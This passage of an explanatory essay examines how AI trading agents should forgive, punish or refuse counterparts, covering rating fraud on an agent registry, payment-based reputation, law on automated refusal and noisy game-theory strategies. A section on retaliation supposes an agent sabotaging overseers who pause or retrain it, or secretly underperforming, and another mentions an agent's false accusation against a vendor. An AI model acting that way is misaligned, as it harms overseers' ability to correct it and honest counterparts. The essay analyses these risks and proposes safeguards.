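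Deposits that a cheat would forfeit can restore the incentive to be honest. In the second case, if tying up money costs 1% per period, a deposit of more than about 11% of the business handled is enough to stop the temptation to cheat from growing with reputation. But deposits make honest business more expensive and are hard to justify for very small payments.

### False ratings in a live registry

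When identities are easy to create, one seller can also write many of its own reviews, a tactic known as a Sybil attack. ERC-8004, which went live in January 2026, is a public standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers with no central operator. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all of the roughly 155,000 ERC-8004 ratings on three blockchains up to mid-May.

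At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. The registry stops an agent's owner from rating the agent, but the owner can simply open another account. Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers flagged as coordinated** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
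| **Ratings from flagged reviewers** | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| **Rated agents with no ratings left once these are removed** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| **Median cost of submitting a rating** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Shared funding does not prove that reviewers have the same owner, and a flagged rating may still be accurate. But if half of the flagged ratings on BNB Smart Chain and Base are wrong, then more than 45% of all ratings there are wrong, well above the one-third at which reputation loses its advantage in the worked example.

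Faking a good score costs almost nothing. On a scale of 0 to 100, a single top rating was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. Longer records offer only modest protection. An agent with 100 honest ratings averaging 80 would need 100 false top ratings to reach 90, and those would cost about 27 cents on Base.

Ruining a competitor's score can be even cheaper. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating and offers a plain average, so one rating of about −155,000 would cut the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to 0, despite its 1,552 existing ratings. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, limiting each reviewer's influence, grouping accounts that share a funder, and requiring evidence of a real transaction.

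A buyer should also limit how much money it risks based on a seller's reputation score. *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes limits on payments between agents, points out that a buyer whose payments depend directly on a global score may risk an arbitrarily large sum. The buyer can start with a small order even if the seller has a perfect rating.

### Using payments as evidence

Payments to businesses that a cheat does not control are harder to fake than reviews. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed a rating system around this principle in *Anduin* and tested it on 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that agents had made through x402, a protocol for automatic online payments.

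Anduin starts with the sellers that a buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend money. Suppose an agent has paid a data provider $5. A fraudster who wants to recommend its own fake service to the agent must first become a customer of that provider. If the fraudster pays the provider $1, that connection can add at most $1 to the fake service's rating, however much money the fraudster then moves between its own accounts. To add another dollar to the rating, the fraudster must pay another dollar to an honest business.

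In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost about 20% of what those buyers spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that counts shared customers. The version of Anduin with the best predictions also ranked the provider that a buyer would try next first for 23.6% of buyers, while a simple count of each provider's customers did so for 3.7%.

These results show that payment records can resist manipulation, but they are weaker evidence about honesty. If a seller cheats a customer who pays once, the payment would still count in the seller's favour. The method also gives a new buyer nothing to start from, and its guarantee fails if a fraudster controls a seller that the buyer already trusts. The method would work best alongside reports of what the seller delivered.

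### Seeing and correcting a record

Public records reduce the disagreements that undermine private opinions, but they also let one agent's mistake affect a supplier's dealings with everyone. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false accusation against its vendor involved only the two of them, but if Haiku had posted it to a public registry, other buyers might have refused to deal with an honest vendor. Under Generous Scoring, the vendor could recover with its next delivery, because only the latest act counts. If the registry averaged all past ratings, the accusation would continue to count against the vendor.

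The ERC-8004 registry gives the vendor few ways to correct such an error. Anyone can read and reply to a rating, but only the reviewer can revoke it, and a revoked rating remains visible with a flag. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers could put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their rating. This would discourage careless accusations as well as dishonest ones, though somebody would have to judge the disputes.

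A report is easier to check if it includes the order, the payment, the promised delivery date and what arrived. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which studies gossip among language-model agents, notes that simple labels for what someone did often fail when messages are untruthful or noisy. An agent that reports "not delivered by Tuesday" instead of "dishonest" lets other buyers draw their own conclusions and gives the vendor a specific claim to answer. If the counterpart is a person, they may also have a legal right to see the record or challenge a refusal based on it.

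## The case against machines that punish people or refuse to cooperate with them

Calculated forgiveness, guarantees against being outscored and reputation systems all lead an agent to withhold cooperation from someone. Critics object on moral and safety grounds when this is done to a person. Some object only to costly punishment, and others to any refusal to cooperate.

The case against refusal depends largely on what the agent would be refusing. An agent that cuts off a household's electricity is withholding something the household needs, even if the household has not paid. An objection to that may not apply to a shop's agent that turns down a request for a discount the shop never owed.

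### Authority and self-defence

One argument is that machines lack the standing to punish. A legitimate punisher must have authority over those it punishes and must answer for its own mistakes. A machine has no such authority, and nobody can usefully sue it or make it feel remorse. Punishment by a machine is therefore illegitimate, however well it works. Many people seem to agree. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) cites research in which people were reluctant to accept AI as a moral decision-maker because they thought it lacked empathy, intentions and moral understanding.

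Defenders of firm agents can reply that the agent need not act in its own name. A cashier who declines a doubtful cheque is applying the shop's policy, and the shop is responsible for the decision. An agent can do the same if a person or firm accepts responsibility for what it does. But this gives the agent no more authority than its principal has. A shop can stop offering discounts to a customer who lied to get one, but it has no general power to fine them. Even if a contract includes a penalty, courts in many countries will reduce or refuse to enforce one that is far out of proportion. Acting for a principal can therefore justify declining concessions, but seldom costly punishment.

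Critics also argue that people usually retaliate to protect themselves, while a machine has no interests of its own to defend and so has no reason to retaliate. In commerce, however, the principal has paid for the missing drinks and may reasonably want the agent to stop ordering more. The argument is stronger when the agent is the only target, as when a user insults a chatbot for fun.

Even then, not everyone accepts that the machine loses nothing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 put its own chance of being conscious at 15–20%. However, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, and Pope Leo XIV have both rejected the idea that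 AI could be conscious. If a machine does have interests, it can usually protect them by ending the conversation, which is a form of withholding, so it would still have no need to make the user worse off.

### Errors repeated at scale

Any agent that responds to defection will sometimes misjudge an honest person. A shopkeeper's misjudgement affects one shop, but a model may repeat the same misjudgement at thousands of firms. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's errors can multiply across conversations and become harder to correct. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a related danger, in which harmless quirks in individual agents combine to cause system-wide failures.

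Suppose agents misread 1% of a million honest dealings. By the same arithmetic as for a single mistake, if they withhold cooperation once for each misreading, the two sides lose a combined 20,000. Adding costly punishment raises the loss to 60,000. The objection is therefore much stronger against costly punishment than against withholding cooperation.

Shared errors are also harder to escape. If ten shops each wrongly turn away 1% of honest customers, and their mistakes are unrelated, practically every honest customer can still buy from at least one of them. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, they will all turn away the same 1%.

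The best reply is that human staff make mistakes too, sometimes out of prejudice, and a company can correct a model more easily than it can retrain thousands of people, because one correction fixes every copy. Excessive generosity is also a bigger problem at scale, since a trick that gets free goods from one copy will probably work on the others. But a company can only correct errors it finds out about, and a customer wrongly turned away may leave without complaining. Anyone who deploys a firm agent on a large scale therefore needs a way for people to report mistakes, and should avoid responses that are hard to undo.

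### People with no alternative

A refusal harms people more when they cannot get what they need elsewhere. A customer with ten shops nearby may lose only a few minutes, but someone who depends on the only pharmacy in town may go without medicine. People who are poor, ill or living in remote places often have the fewest alternatives, so an agent that treats everyone identically will hurt them most.

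The mathematics of forgiveness partly supports this objection. The ceiling on the forgiveness rate rises with how much the counterpart gains from the agent's cooperation. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, it is 63% for someone who gains 3 and 96% for someone who gains 30. A person who depends on a service has so much to lose that even a small chance of refusal should deter them from cheating. Agents therefore need to be least strict with the people who would be hurt most by a refusal.

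The calculation also assumes that people could cooperate if they wanted to. A household that has lost its income can't pay its electricity bill, however likely the agent is to cut it off. Cutting off the household saves the company money but deters nothing, and a fine would only add to the debt.

A supplier can reply that if it never refuses anyone, other customers will have to cover the unpaid bills, and some of them are poor too. This is a good reason to recover debts from people who can pay and to decline extras such as a free upgrade, but it doesn't justify cutting off the basic service automatically. Many countries already restrict when energy companies may disconnect vulnerable households. A customer's dependence on an essential service is therefore a reason not to punish them or withhold the service, but it is barely a reason to grant them further concessions.

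### Retaliation against overseers

The main safety objection is that training an agent to retaliate might teach it more than intended. Askell and colleagues believe that training Claude to behave in even narrow ways often has broad effects on its understanding of what it is. An agent that has learned to retaliate against anyone who lowers its payoff might therefore use sabotage to punish an engineer who pauses or retrains it, since a pause lowers its payoff too. Even withholding cooperation could be dangerous, because the agent might quietly do poor work while appearing to cooperate.

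Defenders of firm agents can answer that an agent can treat its overseers differently from its counterparts. Under the constitution, Claude may openly disagree with its legitimate overseers and refuse to take part in something abhorrent, but it should not lie to them, sabotage their work, secretly hold back effort or resist being shut down. It can follow these rules and still reject a supplier's price. A designer can also put the forgiveness rate in ordinary software that decides whether to send the next order, so that the model need not be trained to retaliate. A fixed rule in that software cannot spread to the model's other behaviour.

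An agent's customers sometimes also help to oversee it. The customers who goaded Anthropic's shopkeeping agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss worked for the company that oversees it. A regulator may pose as a customer, and an ordinary customer's complaint may be the first sign that an agent is malfunctioning. If the agent became less willing to serve people who complained, it would be penalising them for helping to correct it. A firm agent therefore needs a rule that complaints, audits, corrections and shutdowns never count as defections, whoever they come from.

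### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution has different rules for a shop's owner, its customers and its suppliers. The owner who deploys Claude is an "operator", and a customer who talks to it is a "user". Both count as principals, even though the customer is the other party in a sale. A supplier negotiating with the shop is not a principal. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the supplier but not represent its interests, so Claude can turn down a bad offer.

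Claude's rules for dealing with other AI agents are closer to reciprocity. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be courteous to agents that show basic courtesy, and allow it to treat agents with suspicion if they are clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent. Claude should still care about the wellbeing of people in the conversation, even when they are not its principals.

Customers have extra protection because they are users. The shop's owner may restrict what Claude does for them but may not turn it against their basic interests. By default, whatever the owner's instructions, Claude should:

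- tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere;
- never threaten them or manipulate them against their own interests;
- refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

Claude may refuse without giving its reasons, but it may not deliberately do a worse job while implying that it is doing its best. If it has doubts about a task, it should preferably raise them or decline before it starts, since stopping halfway can do more harm than finishing or never starting. For the same reason, an agent that distrusts a wholesaler should hold back its next order rather than cancel one the wholesaler has already loaded.

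Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they accept that rules make more sense when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Customers have that incentive if they can talk a shop agent into discounts, so this reasoning supports giving the agent a fixed limit on discounts.

According to Goa, Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations with abusive users in August 2025, as a last resort after several refusals and attempts to redirect the user had failed. Claude is not supposed to use it when someone seems at risk of harming themselves or others. At launch, users could start a new conversation immediately, so ending one withheld very little from them. Anthropic has not published figures on how often its models do this.

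Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has also prohibited sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company as saying that the rule covers only extreme cases, where the cruelty is repeated and has no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research testing are still allowed. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that the rule is enforced mainly by ending the conversation and that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users. A ban would be a much harsher response, especially for someone who needs the service for work.

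OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to use judgement where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes considering the circumstances of everyone affected, which would cover a supplier as well as the buyer. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

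This arrangement leaves little room for a model to punish anyone on its own initiative. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should warn people about choices they may regret but should not override their judgement. It should also support oversight, correction and shutdown, and should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act. Under this approach, a buyer could tell its agent to stop using a late supplier, and the agent could point out that the supplier had always been reliable before. The agent shouldn't decide for itself that the supplier deserves to suffer, or have another agent impose the penalty.

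Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. It is often difficult to decide how firm to be with people, for example when a supplier misses two deliveries in a row and each time gives an excuse that nobody can check.

### Legal limits on automated refusal

European law already restricts some fully automated refusals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest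 the decision and demand that a human intervene.

These rules may still apply when a human merely approves the machine's output. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. In 2025, it ruled that a customer in Austria was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated credit check had used their data. A mobile phone company had refused the customer a contract costing €10 a month after the check. Later that year, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that firms may automate decisions needed for a contract even if a person could make them.

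Article 22 would rarely apply to the vending-machine agent. It protects people, not companies, so a wholesaler that is a limited company could not use it to challenge a lost order. Declining a small discount would also not normally affect anyone significantly enough for the article to apply.

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, sets out a fuller procedure for online platforms, including marketplaces. A platform has to suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. It has to consider how often they did so, how serious it was and, where possible, what they intended. Whenever a platform restricts someone's account over illegal content or a breach of its terms, it has to give specific reasons and disclose whether it used automation in the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the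 platform may not decide the complaint by automation alone. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body. Most small firms are exempt from the suspension and complaint rules, and the act does not cover a buyer that stops ordering.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders, including those that use algorithms, to give people specific reasons for turning them down. The law is far less strict outside regulated areas such as credit and essential services. Firms in other areas can generally choose whom they deal with, and can decline to place another order, as long as they do not discriminate unlawfully.

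### Firmness with safeguards

Some designers may want an agent that is firm with other agents but always cooperates with people. This avoids harming people directly, but the other agent may be acting for a person or a small business that bears the loss. It also gives cheats a reason to pose as people. Suppose the agent forgives one in three defections by other agents and every defection by people, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. If another agent can pass as a person more than 44% of the time, the average forgiveness rate it faces exceeds the 63% ceiling, and it gains more by defecting than by cooperating.

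Two firm agents can also get stuck in a conflict that no person intended. Yasseri and colleagues mention long-running conflicts between automated editing programs on Wikipedia. Agents that are firm with each other therefore still need to be somewhat forgiving, or to have a person who can step in.

Alternatively, people could set the rules and announce them in advance. This answers much of the objection about standing, because a person or firm is responsible for the rule and counterparts know what will trigger it. But it conflicts with calculated forgiveness, which works only if counterparts can't predict which defections the agent will overlook. If two customers have identical records and the agent suspends only one of them because of a random draw, the firm will struggle to justify the suspension to that customer.

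A rule that ends the punishment once the other party makes amends avoids the problem. The agent can announce that it will stop ordering from any wholesaler that misses a delivery, and start again once the wholesaler sends the goods or refunds the money. The wholesaler then gains little by defecting, even though it can predict exactly what the agent will do. An honest wholesaler can also end the dispute quickly.

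Graduated responses begin with a question or a warning and become firmer only if the failures continue. Suppose a million honest customers each make ten purchases, and the agent wrongly sees a failure in 1% of purchases, with the errors independent of one another. The table shows how many of these customers the agent would suspend, depending on how many warnings it gives first. It also shows the average totals when a permanent defector deals with the same agent, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9:

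| Warnings before suspension | Honest customers suspended | Permanent defector | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 96,000 | 3 | −1 |
| **1** | 4,300 | 5.7 | −1.9 |
| **2** | 110 | 8.1 | −2.7 |

A single warning prevents more than 95% of the wrongful suspensions, and the principal loses only 0.9 more per permanent defector. A permanent defector would earn 20 by cooperating, so it still does worse by defecting. However, a calculating counterpart could defect once and cooperate after the warning, which would gain it 1 and lose the principal 3. The agent can limit this loss by requiring payment in advance or placing smaller orders after a warning, and by not renewing warnings too quickly.

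Several errors can also have the same cause. A courier strike could use up all of an honest supplier's warnings in one week, so the agent should count failures with the same cause as one.

A right of appeal helps most when it works quickly. If a pharmacy's agent wrongly freezes a patient's account, a decision six weeks later is of little use. An essential service should therefore continue until someone has decided the appeal. Cheats may appeal just to gain time, but in the worked example the principal loses 1 for each extra round of service, whereas an honest person who is cut off loses 3.

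The agent can also hand the final decision to a person, which is more practical if it does so only for serious steps. With the example's million customers, a person would need about 8,300 hours to check every wrongly reported failure at five minutes each. If the agent gives one warning first and a person checks only the proposed suspensions, the honest customers' cases would take about 360 hours, or nine weeks' work for one employee. Cases involving real cheats would add to both figures.

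The person reviewing the agent's recommendations has to be able to disagree with them. Yasseri and colleagues describe "automation bias", the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much. Reviewers are more likely to catch errors if they see the order, the payment and the delivery record before they see what the agent recommends. They also need the authority to overrule the agent. The second agent in Anthropic's shop was no substitute for a human reviewer, since it approved most requests for leniency.

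Individual review will be harder in markets where agents deal mainly with each other. Anthropic points out that current institutions assume people can oversee events at human speed, and that dealings between agents may soon outnumber those involving people. In those markets, people could set spending limits and rules for suspension in advance, check a sample of decisions afterwards, and keep individual review for cases where a person would lose something important.

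## Can an agent tell a mistake from exploitation?

If an agent could always recognise a mistake, it could overlook every accident and still respond to every deliberate defection, so forgiving would not make it easier to exploit. Two such agents would recover from errors as well as unconditional cooperators do, and each would lose no more to a permanent defector than tit-for-tat does. The moral objections to refusing people would remain, but advocates of the other positions would have little left to disagree about.

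An agent usually sees only that the drinks did not arrive. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* shows that imperfect monitoring creates a sharp trade-off between cooperating and being hard to exploit. A forgiveness rate below the ceiling is one compromise. Other strategies are designed to improve on it by using more information than the counterpart's last move.

### Three ways to repair a mistake

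Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who is in the wrong. A player that defects by mistake accepts the other side's retaliation and keeps cooperating. Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a poor one (P or S), so it cooperates only if both sides made the same move in the last round. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row.

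Suppose a buyer and a seller use the same strategy and the seller defects by mistake in round 1. The table gives the buyer's move first, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift | Tit-for-two-tats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (seller errs)** | C, D | C, D | C, D | C, D |
| **2** | D, C | D, C | D, D | C, C |
| **3** | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
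| **4** | D, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| **Joint loss (b = 3, c = 1)** | 2 per round until the next error | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Contrition leaves the two sides level, because the buyer recovers in round 2 what it lost in round 1. But it works only if the seller knows it erred. Boyd and Mathew (2021) point out that after a perception error the two sides hold different beliefs about what happened, and cooperation often collapses. Claude 3.5 Haiku's vendor, for example, had sent the goods and had nothing to be contrite about. If both had played contrite tit-for-tat, Haiku would have withheld its next order, the vendor would have seen an unprovoked defection and retaliated, and they would have taken turns punishing each other as two tit-for-tat players do. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) likewise found the strategy much better than tit-for-tat at overcoming implementation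 errors but vulnerable to perception errors. *Don't Look Back in Anger* describes the same problem in political conflicts, where neither side will apologise because each thinks the other owes it an apology.

Win-stay lose-shift repairs both kinds of error because it reacts to payoffs regardless of who was to blame, but it needs a counterpart that uses the same strategy. If a win-stay lose-shift buyer deals with a tit-for-tat seller, one mistake sends them into a three-round cycle in which each averages 0.67 per round instead of 2. The strategy also protects the agent poorly because it cooperates with a constant defector half the time, as srconstantin (2018) notes in a blog post. When δ is 0.9, the defector collects 15.8 and the agent loses 5.3, compared with a gain of 3 and a loss of 1 if the agent plays tit-for-tat. Boyd and Mathew write that neither win-stay lose-shift nor generous tit-for-tat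 has been shown to sustain cooperation when perception errors are frequent. They examine third-party arbitration as an alternative.

Tit-for-two-tats is the simplest remedy for a single error of either kind, because it ignores it. But a counterpart that defects every other round, as some programs did in Axelrod's second tournament, averages 2.5 per round instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating, while the agent's average falls to 0.5. Tit-for-two-tats always cooperates after one defection in the last two rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues calculated that, with a memory of two rounds, b = 3 and c = 1, an agent's chance of cooperating in that situation must average no more than 83% to prevent this exploitation.

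### Forgiver and games with alternating moves

The best remedy changes when one side moves after the other, as when a buyer pays and a seller then delivers. In *Optimality Under Noise*, Neill (2001) found that when players take turns, a single error sends two win-stay lose-shift players into a repeating cycle in which only a third of their moves are cooperative, and makes two tit-for-tat players both defect until another error occurs. Win-stay lose-shift players recover quickly when they move simultaneously.

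A strategy that Neill calls Firm but Fair can recover from a mistake. It defects only when it has just cooperated and the other player defected. If the seller fails to deliver by mistake, the buyer withholds one payment, the seller delivers anyway, and the buyer pays again. In simultaneous play, though, two players using this strategy would keep taking turns defecting after a mistake.

Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested a similar strategy called Forgiver, which defects once after a defection and then cooperates whatever the other side does. They compared all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can follow, in games of 100 rounds with b = 3, c = 1 and 5% errors. Two Forgivers scored about 175 each, whereas two tit-for-tat players scored 105 each and two win-stay lose-shift players 107 each. A permanent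 defector scored 148 against Forgiver, which lost 36, but the defector would have scored 177 by always cooperating.

Zagorsky and colleagues then let the more successful strategies spread from random starting mixtures. In 77% of cases, the population settled into a cooperative group of strategies in which Forgiver had a share of 83%. In another 18%, it ended up with Grim, a strategy that never cooperates again after a single defection, and in 5% with permanent defection. When cooperation was less valuable, with b only twice c, Grim won 52% of the time and a group containing Forgiver 33%. Higher error rates also made a cooperative outcome much less likely. Forgiver is a good choice for an agent that takes turns with others in dealings that usually go well, but a persistent defector can exploit it on every other turn.

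### Tournaments with noise

Tournaments test these strategies against a wider range of opponents. *When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) reports a noisy prisoner's dilemma tournament in which the effective strategies were generally generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did. Tit-for-tat performed rather poorly.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift against the 63 strategies from Axelrod's second tournament, with 1% of moves going wrong. According to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), the generous and contrite versions of tit-for-tat did well and win-stay lose-shift did badly. Because the errors were in carrying out moves, the test provides little evidence of how contrition would cope with misread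 moves.

Strategies that study the counterpart's whole record have done better still. The most relevant is the Derived Belief Strategy, which Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, designed to separate accidents from changes of policy. It works in three steps:

1. It learns rules that predict the other player's moves, such as "always cooperates after mutual cooperation".
2. When a move breaks one of these rules, it goes on acting as if the rule still held and watches the next few rounds.
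3. If the other player returns to its old behaviour, it treats the odd move as noise. If the new behaviour persists, it revises the rule and responds.

The strategy loses a few points by reacting late to a real change. Au and Nau considered this worthwhile because they had found mutual defection hard to escape once it began. In a 2005 competition with 165 programs and 10% noise, their best version came third. The two programs ahead of it were each supported by a team of other programs that lowered their own scores to raise their leader's. Au and Nau calculate that their program would have won if teams had been limited to ten programs. In a later tournament with 176 strategies and 5% noise, it came first, ahead of strategies trained by computer. It works best against counterparts whose behaviour is mostly predictable, and it can learn fewer firm rules about an exploiter that defects at random.

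Simpler record-keeping also helps. When Knight and colleagues replayed Axelrod's second tournament with 1% noise, tit-for-tat fell behind a program by Otto Borufsen that mostly plays tit-for-tat but can break out of a feud. Every 25 rounds, Borufsen's program checks how often the other player has cooperated, and it stops cooperating if that player seems to be moving at random or defecting most of the time. It still finished only tenth, and the winner cooperated slightly less than the average player. Generosity and record-keeping both help against noise, but how much generosity helps depends on the opponents.

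### How people respond when mistakes are possible

People often wait for more evidence before they retaliate. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 participants play repeated donation games that lasted about eight rounds on average. In most sessions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Participants knew the error rate and learned when their own moves had been reversed, but could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. The table shows how they behaved towards the end of a session when b was four times c:

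| Error rate | Cooperated, all rounds | Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | Resumed cooperating after they had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| **1 in 16** | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| **1 in 8** | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Many participants said they ignored the first defection because they assumed it was an error. Participants were less patient when cooperation was worth little. With b at 1.5 times c and an error rate of one in eight, just 17% kept cooperating after a first defection.

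Patient strategies also scored well, provided cooperation was valuable enough. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how each would score against that mixture. With b four times c, tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7 points per game, tit-for-tat 29.0, win-stay lose-shift 25.4 and permanent defection 21.0. With b at 1.5 times c, permanent defection did best. They found no sign that anyone used win-stay lose-shift, perhaps because it seems odd to start cooperating just after both sides have defected.

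Some participants said they had cooperated at first and then defected, hoping that their partners would mistake the defections for errors. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that at most 2% of players in any version of the game used this strategy. Participants also largely overlooked strategies that defect first and then rely on the partner's leniency, although some of these would have earned slightly more than any strategy in common use. The advantage was 5.3% when b was twice c and only 0.2% when b was four times c. Software agents may be less likely to overlook these strategies.

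A little generosity can repair the damage that noise does. Van Lange and colleagues had people exchange coins with a programmed partner. When the partner returned one more coin than it had received, people cooperated more than when it returned the same number. The researchers chose such a small addition partly because a more generous partner would be easier to exploit.

### What a counterpart's record reveals

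An agent can calculate how strongly a defection suggests exploitation. Suppose 90% of counterparts are honest and defect by mistake 5% of the time, while the other 10% are exploiters that defect half the time. A defection is ten times as likely to come from an exploiter as from an honest counterpart, so each one multiplies the odds of facing an exploiter by 10. Each act of cooperation multiplies them by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after d defections and k acts of cooperation they are

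(1/9) × 10^d × 0.53^k.

This gives the following probabilities:

| Counterpart's record | Chance that it is an exploiter |
|---|---|
| **1 defection in 1 round** | 53% |
| **2 defections in 2 rounds** | 92% |
| **1 defection in 10 rounds** | 0.3% |
| **2 defections in 10 rounds** | 6% |
| **3 defections in 10 rounds** | 55% |
| **4 defections in 10 rounds** | 96% |

The same defection can therefore mean a 53% or a 0.3% chance of exploitation, depending on what came before it. An agent that looks only at the last move has to treat both cases alike, so its single forgiveness rate will be too strict with an established supplier or too lenient with a new one. An agent that uses the whole record can forgive the established supplier almost automatically and be careful with the new one.

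The figures depend on how common exploiters are. If only 1% of counterparts were exploiters, the chance that a given counterpart is one would be 9% after one defection and 50% after two in a row. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so here too the agent should count failures with the same cause as one. The 5% has to include misreadings by the agent or third parties.

Counterparts can also change. A wholesaler that has been reliable for years may start cheating when it runs short of money. Suppose there is a 1% chance before each round that an honest counterpart turns into an exploiter. After nine acts of cooperation and then a defection, the chance of facing an exploiter is 18%, compared with 0.3% if counterparts never change. A second defection in the next round raises it to 70%. This supports Au and Nau's approach of tolerating one surprising move but watching the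 next few closely. Recent behaviour should also count for more than old behaviour.

A high probability of exploitation is not always a reason to end the relationship. If the agent keeps cooperating, it averages 1.85 per round with an honest counterpart and still gains 0.5 with an exploiter of this kind. Leaving makes sense if the agent can find a better supplier, or if the threat of leaving would change the exploiter's behaviour. An agent with only one possible supplier may do better to retaliate briefly and then try cooperating again.

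### Exploiters who know the test

The calculation assumes that exploiters defect half the time regardless of how the agent judges them. An exploiter that knows the test can keep its defections just below the threshold. Suppose the agent stops cooperating after three defections in ten rounds, the point at which exploitation becomes more likely than not. A counterpart that defects twice in every ten rounds can continue indefinitely. Over 100 rounds, it gains 20 and the principal loses 60, compared with a loss of about 15 from an honest supplier's mistakes.

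Danny Champion's program, which originally came second in Axelrod's second tournament, shows how large the loss can be with a looser threshold. After the first 25 rounds, it never retaliates as long as the other player has cooperated at least 60% of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player that cooperates exactly 60% of the time averages 2.4 per round, while Champion's program averages 0.8. Both would average 2 if the other player always cooperated.

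The agent can remove the threshold by responding a little to every defection. Under the counting rule Glynatsi and colleagues studied, an agent with a ten-round memory lowers its chance of cooperating by 3.3 percentage points for each defection it remembers. The counterpart saves 1 by defecting and loses an expected 1 over the next ten rounds, so no pattern of defections is profitable. If the relationship lasts only ten rounds on average, the reduction must be about 5.7 points, because the relationship may end before the counterpart takes the full loss. At that rate, an honest supplier with a 5% error rate would lose about 3% of its orders. Where orders can vary in size, the agent could shrink them by the same percentage instead of refusing some at random.

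A cap on exposure limits the loss even if the agent has misjudged the counterpart. This argument is based on arithmetic, not experiments. Suppose the agent may lose no more than 6 to a counterpart's defections before it insists on delivery before payment. To allow for honest mistakes, the limit has to rise by at least 0.15 per round. At that rate, an exploiter could take at most 21 over 100 rounds, compared with 60 under the three-in-ten rule. Some honest suppliers would also reach the cap through bad luck, but they would only have to wait until delivery to be paid.

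An agent could deter exploiters by investigating failures at random instead of investigating every one. In a relationship that lasts ten rounds on average, future cooperation adds about 18 to the counterpart's payoff, while one defection adds 1. If a check reliably revealed the cause of a failure, and the agent ended the relationship whenever the cause was deliberate, checking about 6% of failures would be enough to remove the expected gain from deliberate defection. The checks have to be unpredictable, since an exploiter could otherwise behave well whenever one was due.

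The evidence for random checks is theoretical and indirect. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2015) models people who see limited information about a new partner's past behaviour before they play. It shows that universal defection remains stable however much people can observe. Checks may therefore help protect existing cooperation, but designers cannot rely on them to create it among defectors.

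Asking for an explanation has somewhat more support. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* reports simulations of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players could apologise, forgive or take revenge. Sincere apologies led to more cooperation even when mistakes were frequent, and players forgave when they had evidence that the other side would keep its future commitments. But an exploiter can also apologise, so an apology is better evidence of a mistake if it comes with a refund, which removes the gain from defecting.

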